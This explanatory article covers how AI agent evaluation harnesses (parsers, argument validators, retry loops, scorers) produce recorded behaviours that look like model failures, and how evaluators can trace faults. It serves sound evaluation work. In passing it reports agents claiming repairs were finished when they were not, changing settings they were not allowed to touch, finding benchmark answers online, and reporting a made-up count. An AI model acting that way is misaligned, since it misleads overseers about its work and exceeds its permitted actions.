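# Evaluation-harness artifacts that look like model failures

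## How a model's output becomes a recorded behaviour

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. On its own, the model only writes text. The software around it is the *agent harness*, which many authors call a scaffold. The harness builds the model's context, which is the text the model receives. The model can reply with a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments, such as a request to delete a particular record. The harness reads the tool calls in the reply, runs them and returns the results to the model. It also decides when to retry, and it repeats this cycle until the work ends or a limit is reached.

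Developers and outside evaluators test agents by setting them tasks in a controlled environment, such as a copy of a customer database, and scoring what happens. The *evaluation harness* is the agent harness together with the test's tools, environment, logging and scorer. Usage varies a little. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for instance, uses the term only for the infrastructure that supplies tasks, records steps and grades results, and lists the agent harness separately. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, credit the coding agent SWE-agent (2024) with the first demonstration that redesigning the interface can substantially change an agent's performance without changing the model.

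Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to delete one expired record, number 17, and the log shows nine delete commands. The harness may have rejected the first eight because the record number arrived as text and the tool required a numeral. In that case, only one record was deleted, even though the log seems to show an agent repeatedly destroying data. The nine apparent deletions would be a *harness artifact*, meaning a recorded behaviour or score that would disappear or change materially if someone altered the harness in a way irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure.

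Because of the last condition, nobody can call a behaviour an artifact without first stating what the test is for. If the test is about whether agents delete more than their instructions allow, then accepting "17" as well as 17 is an irrelevant change, and a pattern that vanishes with it was an artifact. Removing the delete tool would also make the pattern vanish, but that would not show that it was an artifact, because access to the tool is part of what the test is about. In a test of whether a model follows argument formats exactly, the same eight refusals would be the finding.

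### One tool call, link by link

The harness affects the outcome before the model writes anything, because it selects what the model sees. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) acknowledges that its test software inflated the count of malformed calls by not showing models the list of parameters each tool takes. Sometimes the model does not run at all. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026), Ollama, a program for running models locally, refused requests for certain models with the message that they do not support tools. The software in between turned each refusal into an ordinary assistant message containing a generic error text, so anyone reading the message stream would think the model had chosen not to use its tools.

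Once the model has produced text, a *parser* turns it into structured tool calls. The parser looks for particular markers, so it can miss a request that the model phrases differently. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) reports such a mismatch in a test on security logs. The mismatch lowered scores, but the evaluation script finished without reporting an error, and only comparing the raw outputs with the format the parser required could reveal the problem. A very tolerant parser, however, can map a wrong answer onto the right category. Parsers can also add actions. Joshi's catalogue of harness design decisions and their failure cases, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), includes a case in which a reply breaks off partway through a tool call and the harness runs the partial call as if it were complete.

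The next step is *argument validation*, which checks a call's arguments against a schema of permitted fields, types and values. If the check fails, the tool does not run. The harness usually returns an error, and the model may try again, so the log gains entries that look like deletions even though nothing was deleted. A request that passes the check can still be changed afterwards. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of defects in evaluation software, describes a scoring package that accepted a configuration value as valid and then silently used a different one for two of its model types.

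The harness then runs the accepted call, but the action it executes may differ from the one the model specified. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through mouse and keyboard, compared model responses with the input events that reached the application. One harness turned a request to scroll down by five wheel clicks into an upward scroll of 600. All six repetitions of the scroll-direction test failed before this was corrected and passed afterwards. Another harness silently dropped every tool call after the first in a reply. In both cases, the log of executed actions alone would make the harness's error look like the model's.

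When a tool does its work, it changes the environment, for example by deleting a row or rewriting a file. A call can also run without changing anything, because the record may already be gone, and a single call can change a lot, as when deleting a customer also removes that customer's orders. The reported result may not match what happened. In Joshi's own harness, a command with a three-second timeout was reported as timed out but kept running and completed its side effect.

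Whatever the harness reports becomes part of the context for the model's next step, so a faulty report can change what the model does. Joshi describes a case in which a file read starts early, the provider then refuses the rest of the reply, and the harness tells the model that the read did not run. If the model then reads the file again, it is acting sensibly on false information, but the log will show an unnecessary repetition that the model really did produce.

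The final steps are logging and scoring. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, define a log as any record from using an AI system, including prompts, responses, tool calls, tool outputs, error codes and timestamps. Few logs contain all of these, and a scorer typically uses only part of what is there. This can produce misleading scores. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a scorer that credited tool use whenever the expected tool's name appeared anywhere in the model's text. A small model scored 0.650 by writing fluent prose about the subject, but a stricter check showed that it never produced a tool call, even under the most favourable conditions.

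### Attempts, executed calls and effects

Careless logging merges three different events in this chain. An *attempt* is a tool call the model emitted, whether or not the harness accepted it. An *executed call* is an attempt that the harness accepted and ran. An *effect* is a change in the state of the environment, such as a deleted record. For example, suppose a model sends the same delete command six times. Four fail validation and two run, but only one of those two deletes a record. That makes six attempts, two executed calls and one effect.

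In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use separate variables for the model's proposal and the executed action, and note that one model invocation may lead to zero or more actions. They also place the environment and the criteria for success outside the agent harness, so a harness's own report of success is not enough to establish whether anything happened. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booked flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

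Published safety measures count violations at different points between a model's output and the recorded behaviour. The unsafe tool-call rate in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) is the share of test episodes in which the agent invokes a tool from a predefined unsafe list. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) confirms a violation only through executed actions and their observable effects. Both measures are defensible, but their rates count different events. The first kind of measure also depends on whether calls are recorded before or after validation, because only a recorder placed before validation captures the calls that validation rejects.

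### Four sources of failure, and the pairing

An observed failure can start in the model, the agent harness, the tools or environment, or the scorer. In a clear model error from *cua-speedrun*, the model described a triple-click but emitted a double-click, and the harness ran what it received. The reversed scroll was an agent harness error. A missing program is an environment fault, and Dubois and colleagues list unavailable tools, along with unclear instructions, among the factors outside an AI system's control. The keyword count was a scorer fault, as is one that Anthropic mentions from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A task might ask for a script without naming a file path while its tests assume a particular one, so the agent can do the work and still fail.

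Sorting failures this way works for simple cases, but many failures do not fit because they have two causes. A *model-harness interaction* is a behaviour that appears only when a particular model runs in a particular harness, so neither alone explains it. The best evidence on how this happens comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*. They read 3,037 well-discussed bug reports from two command-line agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. In 255 of the reports, the failure depended on both a specific model response and how the harness handled it.

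Sixty-two of those bugs began with tool arguments that the harness did not handle properly, and what the user saw depended on the software. LangChain often passes the underlying programming error straight on, and 11 of its 12 cases ended in a crash. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model and allows another try, and 13 of its 29 cases became a *retry loop*, a run of identical or equivalent actions repeated after errors without progress. In CrewAI, 5 of 7 cases surfaced as raw error text in the output. The same sort of slip therefore enters one log as a crash and another as obsessive repetition. (The sample consists of reports that drew discussion, so these figures describe how failures take shape and say little about how often they occur.)

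*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran five models under several harnesses on the same tasks. One harness, OpenHands, ends a run after repeated identical failing actions. This happened in 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had sent an edit command without its required content. On one task, Kimi K3 worked out a design and sent the faulty edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run before any code was written. The same design passed under two other harnesses. Both the model and the harness are at fault, since the other models seldom triggered the rule and Kimi K3 finished the task under other harnesses. Fixing either one would probably remove the failure, though with only one counted run per task, some of the difference may be chance.

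The developers who maintain this software also have trouble deciding whether the harness or the model is at fault. Users proposed a harness-side fix or complained about the harness in 168 of the 255 reports that Chen and colleagues studied. Developers merged a change to the harness in 62 and explicitly attributed the problem to the model in 39. In 116, they joined the discussion but didn't settle where the fix belonged. In one report, Codex had overwritten a user's changes to a file. The user asked for a check on the file's version before each edit, and a developer replied that the problem needed to be fixed in the model.

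A good model should arguably cope with an awkward harness, and if it fails under many reasonable harnesses, the failure can be attributed to the model. But a single test usually involves a single harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that context, parsing, retries and stopping are all harness decisions, so any score is a joint product of the model and the harness. For someone about to deploy that exact pairing, the failure is real whichever part caused it. It becomes an artifact when the evaluator reports it as a trait of the model.

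### Why the distinction weighs more in safety tests

A capability test estimates what a system can do, while a safety test often estimates its disposition, meaning what it tends to do when it has the choice. If a harness fault corrupts one task in a hundred-task capability test, the score changes by at most one percentage point. In a safety test, a few false records of harm can be enough to attribute a harmful tendency to the model, because the finding may rest on those records alone rather than on an average over many tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a safety analysis may need only a small number of identified incidents, and they give database deletion by a coding agent as an example.

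Using pass-or-fail scores does not avoid these artifacts. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a minor syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire Git branch (a line of work in a code repository). Both get the same final score, so evaluators have to read the logs, which contain the artifacts. Safety scores can also mislead. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) includes tasks in which the right course is to investigate fully and then not act. An agent that stops investigating early fails such a task even though it did nothing harmful, so a low score on these tasks does not necessarily mean more unsafe actions.

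Attempted actions matter as well as their effects. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, ran agents through 1,500 generated scenarios in a simulated financial system, under one regime that blocked unsafe transactions and another that let them through. Attempted violations substantially outnumbered executed ones. An evaluator who checked only the accounts under the blocking regime would have found them in order and missed the agents that kept trying to break the rules.

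## How strict argument validation produces retry loops

A blocked call is evidence of a harmful tendency only if the harness blocked it because of what the call would have done. In one example from Yu's financial simulation, an agent tried to transfer $2,000 in one step, which was over the limit, so the blocked request was itself the violation. Argument validation blocks calls because of their form, so it can repeatedly reject a request that the user wanted.

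### A constructed example: one snapshot, seven attempts

JSON Schema, a widely used format for tool schemas, permits extra fields by default. A developer makes validation strict by setting `additionalProperties` to false, and the validator then rejects any call with an unlisted field, even when every listed field is correct.

In a constructed example, an evaluator tells an agent to delete an expired snapshot, a saved copy of a disk. The delete tool takes a single field, the snapshot's identifier. The model sends the right identifier but adds a "reason" field containing "expired". The validator rejects the call before the tool runs, and the harness returns "Invalid arguments". Because the message doesn't name the offending field, the model has to guess what went wrong. It reformats the identifier, rewords the reason and at one point repeats the same call, but it keeps the extra field each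 time. After six rejections, it leaves the field out. The validator accepts the seventh call, and the tool deletes the snapshot.

In this run, the agent tried to call the delete tool seven times. Only one call executed, and it made one deletion, which the evaluator had authorised. A log scanner that searches the model's output for the tool's name will count seven deletions. It may also flag the run for persistence, since the agent kept sending a destructive command after six rejections.

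Several things had to go wrong together. The model added a field that the tool did not list, then did not realize this was the problem. If the validator had ignored the unknown field, the first call would have succeeded. If the error had named the field, the next call probably would have succeeded. If the scanner had compared the list of snapshots before and after the run, it would have found one missing, regardless of the number of attempts.

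The example also assumes that a rejected call changes nothing. This is true when the check comes before the tool runs, but tools can also fail partway through their work. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) lists 1,917 candidate episodes in which an agent's code reached at least one database write before the line that raised an error. A call that times out may also have succeeded. Guessing can cause harm too. If the model suspects that the identifier is wrong and tries another one without the extra field, the harness will delete the wrong snapshot.

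### The expected number of attempts

Suppose that each attempt passes validation with probability p, independently of the others, and that the harness stops after k attempts. The model makes attempt number j only if the previous j − 1 attempts all failed, and the probability of that is (1 − p)^(j − 1). Summing this over every j from 1 to k gives the expected number of attempts:

(1 − (1 − p)^k) / p

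With a cap of ten attempts, the formula gives about 4.5 for p = 0.2 and 1.05 for p = 0.95. If two models had these pass rates and were equally careful about what they delete, the scanner would report more than four times as many deletions for the one with the lower pass rate.

The expected number of snapshots deleted is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because the run ends once the harness accepts a call. That is 0.89 for p = 0.2 and almost exactly 1 for p = 0.95, so the model with p = 0.2 deletes slightly fewer snapshots on average, despite having four times as many recorded deletions. The ratio of attempts to actual deletions is 1/p, which depends only on how well the model's calls fit the schema.

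| Chance that an attempt passes (p) | Expected attempts, cap of 10 | Expected deletions, cap of 10 | Expected attempts, cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 4.46 | 0.89 | 5.00 |
| 0.05 | 8.03 | 0.40 | 18.46 |

The cap has little effect on the number of attempts when a model usually gets the format right, but largely determines it when the model rarely does. At p = 0.05, raising the cap from 10 to 50 more than doubles the expected number of attempts. A difference in repetition between two harnesses with different caps may therefore come from the caps.

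Under the same assumptions, a model with p = 0.95 would need seven or more attempts only about once in 64 million runs. If a model that normally formats its calls well produces a run like the one above, then almost certainly either the attempts were not independent or something about that run made the format unusually hard.

### Invented fields in newer models

Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, investigated a real case much like the extra "reason" field. It occurred in Pi, a coding agent whose edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Two then-new Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added extra fields to these entries, such as "requireUnique", "matchCase", "notes" and "cost". Pi rejected the calls and asked the model to try again. In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new texts were correct to the byte, so Pi was rejecting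 edits whose content was correct. Neither older Claude models nor the Codex models that Ronacher tested showed the fault.

The failure also depended heavily on context. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered it. Ronacher could reproduce it only with another user's transcripts, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem. When one of those sessions was continued, about 20% of Opus 4.8's edit calls failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate.

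Switching on strict tool use eliminated the failures in Ronacher's runs. As Ronacher understands it, the provider's software then stops the model from producing any field name that the schema does not permit, so the validator has nothing to reject. Anthropic's documentation page *Strict tool use* warns that without this mode Claude may send the text "2" where a tool expects the number 2, or leave out required fields. Anyone building an evaluation harness with a strict validator should therefore expect some format errors when strict mode is off.

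Ronacher hypothesizes that newer models are worse at this because their training rewarded calls that were slightly wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, has a simpler edit tool that takes a file path, an old text, a new text and one optional setting. Ronacher read the compressed code of its client program and found that it converts argument types, accepts alternative field names and silently discards unknown fields. If Anthropic trained the models in a harness like that, a call with a stray field would still have completed the task and been rewarded, so training would have done little to discourage stray fields. Ronacher also guesses that the models learned an edit-call format with one optional extra field. Pi's format has no such field, so they would make up a plausible name each time, which would explain why the names vary so much.

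The observations fit the hypothesis but are only a weak test of it. The released client's tolerance is visible, but Ronacher acknowledges that the training environment is not. The success of strict mode doesn't favor this hypothesis over others, because strict mode would block an invented field whatever caused the model to produce it. A better test would give the same model several edit tools that differ to varying degrees from Claude Code's format, and check whether the error rate rises with the difference. Ronacher does not report such a test, and most of the figures come from a single user's session.

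Although the cause isn't settled, the observation matters when comparing models. If a newer model strongly tends to format edit calls in a particular way, an unusual schema will make it look more erratic than its predecessor, even though it may be better at editing. In a safety test with a strict delete tool, the same tendency could make the newer model look more destructive.

### Why attempts are not independent

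Users report retry loops that end only when someone stops them. A 20% failure rate does not by itself explain these loops. If attempts were independent, each edit would take 1.25 attempts on average, and six failures in a row would happen about once in 15,600 edits.

The main reason is that the harness keeps the rejected calls and their errors in the context the model uses to write its next attempt. A clear error can raise the chance that the next attempt passes. A vague one gives the model almost no useful information, while the rejected calls remain as examples of how to call the tool, and language models tend to continue patterns in their context. Kimi K3's four faulty edit commands, each missing the required content, look like this kind of repetition. Chen and colleagues also note that a retry loop pollutes the agent's context, which affects its later work.

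Sampling settings can make retry loops worse. At temperature 0, a model in principle always picks the most probable next token, so if one attempt barely changes the context, the next is likely to be nearly identical. *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop* describes rare but repeatable cases, at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, in which the model kept calling one tool with the same parameters even though the tool answered every time. Because loops can occur without any rejection, an evaluator who finds one should check that there were errors before blaming the validator.

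Putting the average pass rate into the formula also gives too low a number of attempts whenever the rate varies between runs, because the expected count is a convex function of p. Suppose that, depending on the context, the model always gets the format right in half of all runs and never does in the other half. The average pass rate is 0.5, for which the formula predicts 2.0 attempts under a cap of ten. The true average is 5.5, because half the runs take one attempt and half take ten. Ronacher's results suggest that such variation is realistic, since the same model with the same tool failed in some histories but never in a fresh prompt.

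### What harnesses do with a bad argument

The bug study by Chen and colleagues includes 62 reports of unexpected tool arguments. Of these, 19 described retry loops, 19 described crashes, and 14 described an error displayed in place of the normal output. Another nine described silent errors, in which the agent seemed to carry on normally but produced a wrong result, and one described a hang. Unexpected arguments account for more than half of the 33 retry loops in the whole collection.

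All 19 of those loops occurred in the two command-line agents, 13 in Gemini-CLI and 6 in Codex. LangChain had none, because it usually crashes where Gemini-CLI lets the model try again. The same model might therefore produce short, incomplete transcripts in LangChain and long, repetitive ones in Gemini-CLI.

These figures apply to the snapshot example only by analogy. Chen and colleagues use "unexpected arguments" for a real field whose value is missing, badly formed or mishandled by the harness. They put invented field names in a separate category with invented tools, and found only 11 cases in it, of which six were crashes and one was a retry loop. The study therefore shows that a bad argument can start a loop, but it contains little direct evidence about extra fields.

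Gemini-CLI issue 5629 describes a retry loop that began when a user asked the agent to edit a file. The model called the replace tool, which finds an exact passage and replaces it, but the passage it supplied did not exactly match anything in the file. The tool reported that it had found no occurrences. The agent reread the file, sent another edit with the same fault, and kept repeating this until it reached the iteration limit or the user closed the session. The error message was accurate, but it didn't indicate how the supplied passage differed from the text in the file.

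The arguments had the right form, and no schema was involved. The tool ran but found nothing to replace, so the calls executed without changing anything. Counting executed calls instead of attempts would therefore not have corrected this example, though it would have corrected the snapshot one.

Reece (2025) describes a similar loop in Gemini CLI, over edits to a style sheet. After exact matching failed repeatedly, the model generated a plan to bypass it by reading the whole file, removing the block and writing everything back. Strict matching is meant to keep edits precise, but it can encourage workarounds like this one, which replaces a narrow edit with an overwrite of the entire file. The workaround is reasonable, but a mistake would do much more damage.

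The issue counts are not failure rates, because bug trackers do not record the total number of tool calls or sessions. If a model sends a bad argument and corrects it on the next attempt, nobody files a report. Chen and colleagues also used different criteria for each project when selecting well-discussed reports. A Gemini-CLI report needed either a linked code change or three commenters besides its author, while a LangChain report needed both. About 43% of the Gemini-CLI bugs that reached this filter passed it, compared with 10% for LangChain. The users differ too, since LangChain's are mostly developers who combine it with models they choose themselves. The comparison is therefore evidence of what bad arguments lead to in reported cases, but it cannot show that Gemini-CLI loops more often than LangChain crashes.

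Developers had merged harness changes for 22 of the 62 reports by the time of the study, and these changes commonly added a check that runs before the tool. One stopped a crash in Gemini-CLI's file reader by rejecting calls with an undefined path. The check is sensible, but it replaces the crash with a rejection, which can start a retry loop if the harness returns rejections to the model.

A harness can also record a malformed call as a failure without retrying it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), a study of a system that checks whether agents have permission to act, ran 108 harmless trials and recorded no strict completions. In 67 of them, the cause was a malformed tool call or payload, and one example the paper gives is a record deletion. The paper lists retrying after a failed schema check as one likely fix. Retries would probably rescue many of those trials,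 but they would also add extra delete calls to the log for a single permitted deletion.

### Clearer schemas and error messages

If vague rules and error messages prolong retry loops, clearer ones should shorten them. Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested this in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* by changing only the interface. Their agent had to diagnose software faults from logs, metrics, configuration files and code. It received a prose description of each tool in one condition, a JSON Schema in another, and the same schema with structured error messages identifying the faulty field in a third. The researchers generated the prose and schemas from the same specification, so every condition contained the same information about the rules.

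The study tested one small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on eight tasks with three random seeds and limits of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. It excluded 12 of the 288 runs because of timeouts.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with structured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the tool's rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that did not advance the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
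| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas cut invalid calls by about 31%, but unproductive valid calls more than tripled. Together, the two kinds came to 6.3 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas, against an average step limit of seven, so nearly every step was wasted in every condition. Because unproductive calls include repeated calls that yield nothing new, a model can keep looping with a better interface without producing errors.

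The structured errors made no difference to any of these averages, but good error messages may still matter. A model this small may be unable to use them, and today's leading agents run on far more capable models. The study also measured recovery as completing the task after an invalid call. No run completed its task, so the study could not detect any improvement in recovery. Because decoding was deterministic, the three seeds may have added little independent evidence.

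One of its results fits the formula well. The number of invalid calls rose with the step limit in all three conditions, although more steps never led to success. When a model keeps failing in the same way, the amount of misuse recorded depends partly on when the harness stops it.

### Scorers that count rejected calls

A retry loop becomes a false record of harm only if a scorer counts attempted actions as completed ones. No published case seems to match the snapshot example exactly, with a validator rejecting delete calls and a scorer reporting them as destruction. However, some scorers could make this mistake, and one published count comes fairly close to it.

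*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) scores safety with 20 fixed rules that check only a call's tool name and arguments, not whether the tool ran or changed anything. Some of the rules search the arguments for words such as "bypass" and "evade". A harmless explanation in an invented "reason" field could trigger one of these rules, and could trigger it again on each retry if the scorer counted calls. Even without such a loop, the rules fired on between 1.4% and 3.4% of each model's benign runs with tools. The evaluation in *how agents fail* similarly wraps every tool call in an interceptor that searches its inputs and outputs for suspicious text patterns.

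The nearest published case concerns deletions of files that did not exist. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 21 general-purpose tools and unethical requests framed as ordinary office work. The tools returned simulated replies during the test. *Lumen-bench* later replayed the stored calls in a mock organisation to see what would have changed, and counted 1,602 file deletions. If a call names a file that the mock organisation does not have, the replay software creates an entry for it and marks that entry as deleted, which an appendix describes as an attempted deletion. The organisation contains only five document paths, and the models could not see them, so the number of existing files deleted in the replay may be much lower.

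In the same replay, a delete call that matches nothing adds one to the deletion total, but a filter that matches nothing leaves the exclusion total unchanged. When Qwen3-14B tried to exclude job candidates by their social background, the replay recorded no exclusions because the criteria did not match any attribute of the mock candidates. The model reported 54, a number it had taken from the simulated reply.

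Unlike in the snapshot example, no validator rejected the calls, and the requests were harmful, so even a failed deletion is evidence that the model was willing to comply. Bonás and colleagues also warn that their counters do not measure real harm, and their main measure of harmful action does not use those counters. Still, a reader who took the figure of 1,602 from the results without reading the appendix would mistake attempts for effects. Overall, the replay changed the mock organisation in 74.42% of the 16,822 cases in which a model had made a call with substantive arguments. In the rest, nothing changed, even under rules that record some attempts as changes.

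Counting each episode at most once partly solves the problem, because seven attempts at one snapshot then count the same as one. *From Evidence to Action* applies this rule to all its measures, and the unsafe tool-call rate in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* is also a share of episodes. But if the harness had given up after ten rejections, a measure based on attempts would still record one deletion when there had been none. *From Evidence to Action* addresses this by letting one of its diagnostic measures include blocked actions while another requires that an action was executed. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) points out that reducing an episode to a single yes or no can also make a blocked attempt impossible to tell apart from an irreversible deletion.

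Some evaluators include this distinction in their instructions. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) uses a language model to judge how likely an agent's actions were to cause harm, and instructs it to base this on outcomes. If a risky call met an error and did not run, the judge should usually rate a harmful outcome as "certainly not" likely, with exceptions for failed attempts that can still cause some risk. A judge following these instructions would disregard the six rejected calls in the snapshot run and consider only the one deletion, which the user had requested.

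## Reading the transcripts and locating the fault

An evaluator who sees a worrying score should first read the transcripts behind it. A *transcript* is the complete record of a run, including the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Anthropic does not take evaluation scores at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published computational research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive agent harness, the score rose to 95%. Because the grading and the harness both changed, the two scores don't show how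 much each change contributed.

Good results need the same scrutiny. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for agents, describes an Anthropic engineer who was about to report a large improvement in a newer model. The transcripts showed that the model often added LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database query returns, and that these happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once the engineer fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

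### Choosing which runs to read

Reading only the runs a scanner flagged reveals its false alarms but not the cases it missed. For rare and serious events, Kirgis and colleagues advise designing the search to miss as little as possible, since people can check a small number of flagged runs by hand. To estimate what the search missed, the evaluator also needs to read a random sample of unflagged runs. If a sample of n runs contains no missed cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of missed cases is about 3/n. After 60 clean runs, the rate could still be about 5%, or 500 missed cases among 10,000 unflagged runs.

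The sample should include runs that passed. The experiments in *When Agents Fail* showed that a run can end abnormally and still receive credit for its task.

According to Anthropic, when a frontier model scores zero across many trials, the task is usually broken. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. A zero can also mean that the agent barely ran. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which tests many agents in a common harness, reports that some agents fail silently when a provider limits their requests, and the evaluation software then records a wrong answer.

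Refusals can also lower scores. The UK's AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 runs on 71 hacking challenges to find out whether pass rates reflected ability, and identified refusal as one way a capable model can fail. A refusal is real model behaviour, but it is not evidence of inability. A safety test that records no misuse also needs checking, because an agent cannot misuse a delete tool that never loaded.

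### What to read beside each call

For each important tool call, the evaluator should line up four records.

| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The model's raw output | What the model requested, before the parser changed or dropped anything |
| The validator's verdict | Whether the harness accepted the call |
| The exact error text in the model's context | What the model could have known before its next attempt |
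| The state before and after | What the call changed |

Evaluators can easily overlook the third record, because a harness may log a detailed error for developers while sending the model only "Invalid arguments". Someone who reads the developers' version will think the model ignored a message that it never received. Kirgis and colleagues note that the agent's instructions may come from the benchmark, the agent harness and the model provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received. They also recommend keeping the grader's input, rubric and decision with the log.

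### Signs that point to the harness

The same error in unrelated tasks suggests a common cause. A task about snapshots and one about calendars may share little except the harness and the model. If several models make the error, the harness or its tools are the more likely source. If only one does, that model may tend to make calls that don't suit the harness, like the edit calls with invented fields in Ronacher's example.

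Failures may also cluster by tool. If the delete tool rejects 40% of calls and the other tools reject 2%, the evaluator should read the delete tool's schema and description. Some tools are harder to use, though, so the rejected arguments matter more than the rate. The harness is more likely to be at fault when the model's reasoning identifies the correct action, the arguments match it, and the validator rejects the call over something unrelated. For example, the reasoning might correctly conclude that snapshot 17 should be deleted, and the call might include the identifier 17 but fail because of an extra "reason" field.

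One such run may still be an accident. The repair system in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) traces a failure back from the last step to the steps that caused it, and changes the harness only after merging diagnoses from different tasks that indicate the same flaw. However, the system assigns every diagnosis to one or more harness layers, so an evaluator would have to consider separately whether the model was at fault.

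Other patterns suggest that the harness is not at fault. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents tried to repair faults in running services. In 756 of 1,948 failures, the agent declared the repair finished while the service was still outside its required limits, and in 448 it changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change. If the tools worked and the agent could have seen the service's condition, a validator or parser fault probably doesn't explain these failures. Even so, *Incident-Arena* attributes differences between its configurations to the model and harness together, because the experiment did not isolate the model's contribution.

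*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the environment before blaming the agent. The faults to look for include broken dependencies, mismatched permissions, out-of-date test data and tests that give different results on identical code.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs revealed

Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They inspected about a tenth of the transcripts, 2,184 from four benchmarks, and analyzed failures using 1,634 from three. GPT-5 checked each transcript against written rubrics for problems such as tool failures and "environmental barriers", which include crashed browsers and missing software packages.

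| Benchmark | Barrier, failed runs | Barrier, successful runs | Tool failure, failed runs | Tool failure, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 56.4% | 2.3% | 32.1% | 24.5% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 43.8% | 28.0% | 97.7% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | 40.3% | 10.6% | 89.7% | 83.9% |

Tool failures were almost as common in successful runs as in failed ones, and on SciCode slightly more common, so a tool error in a failed run is weak evidence of why it failed. Barriers look much more important, but on AssistantBench their definition exaggerates the contrast between failed and successful runs. The rubric there flags a barrier only when a run ends without a final answer, and such a run can hardly succeed.

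The rubrics also define what is at fault in some cases. On AssistantBench, if the same navigation action fails twice in a row and the agent doesn't change its approach, this counts as the agent's tool failure. The rubric's example is an agent that clicks three times in the same place to close a pop-up. This would count as the agent's failure even if the harness had been sending the clicks to the wrong coordinates.

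The inspection also revealed shortcuts, including eight cases in which agents found a benchmark's answers online. It exposed a serious fault in an agent harness from the official repository of TAU-bench, a customer-service test. The harness showed models worked examples that included items from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this harness and excluded those runs from their accuracy results.

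The published examples of unsafe actions, such as charging a flight to the wrong credit card, come from the same harness. The leak would normally inflate scores, but a model might also copy booking details from a worked example into another customer's booking. Rerunning those tasks without the worked examples would show whether the unsafe actions persist.

### Assigning a failure to an edge and a side

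A common vocabulary helps evaluators record where they think a fault lies. *Model or Harness* offers a taxonomy of 41 failure modes in agent systems, whose components are the model, harness, user, tools, memory and environment. It assigns each failure mode an *edge*, the interaction between two components in which the failure originates, and a *fault side*, the component that needs repair. For example, a malformed call and a tool that misreports its result could both belong to the edge between model and tools, but the first would require further training of the model and the second a repair to the tool. Faults in the environment or the grader require changes to the test.

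The taxonomy's worked examples come from public benchmarks, developers' reports on their models and logged runs. To test whether others could apply it consistently, *Model or Harness* compared labels from four frontier models with human labels. The best model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

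If chance alone would produce 10% agreement, a kappa of 0.76 means agreement on about 78% of cases. This is good evidence that at least the best of the four judges can use the categories, but it doesn't show whether repairing the named side would remove the failure.

The snapshot run, with its vague error and seven delete attempts, needs more than one entry. On the edge between model and tools, the model was at fault for sending an extra field that the schema did not list. The repeated delete attempts belong to the edge between model and harness, and the repair belongs in the harness because its error message did not name the field. The report of seven deletions is a fault in the scorer. An evaluator explaining that report should cite the scorer first, because fixing the scorer alone would have corrected the count.

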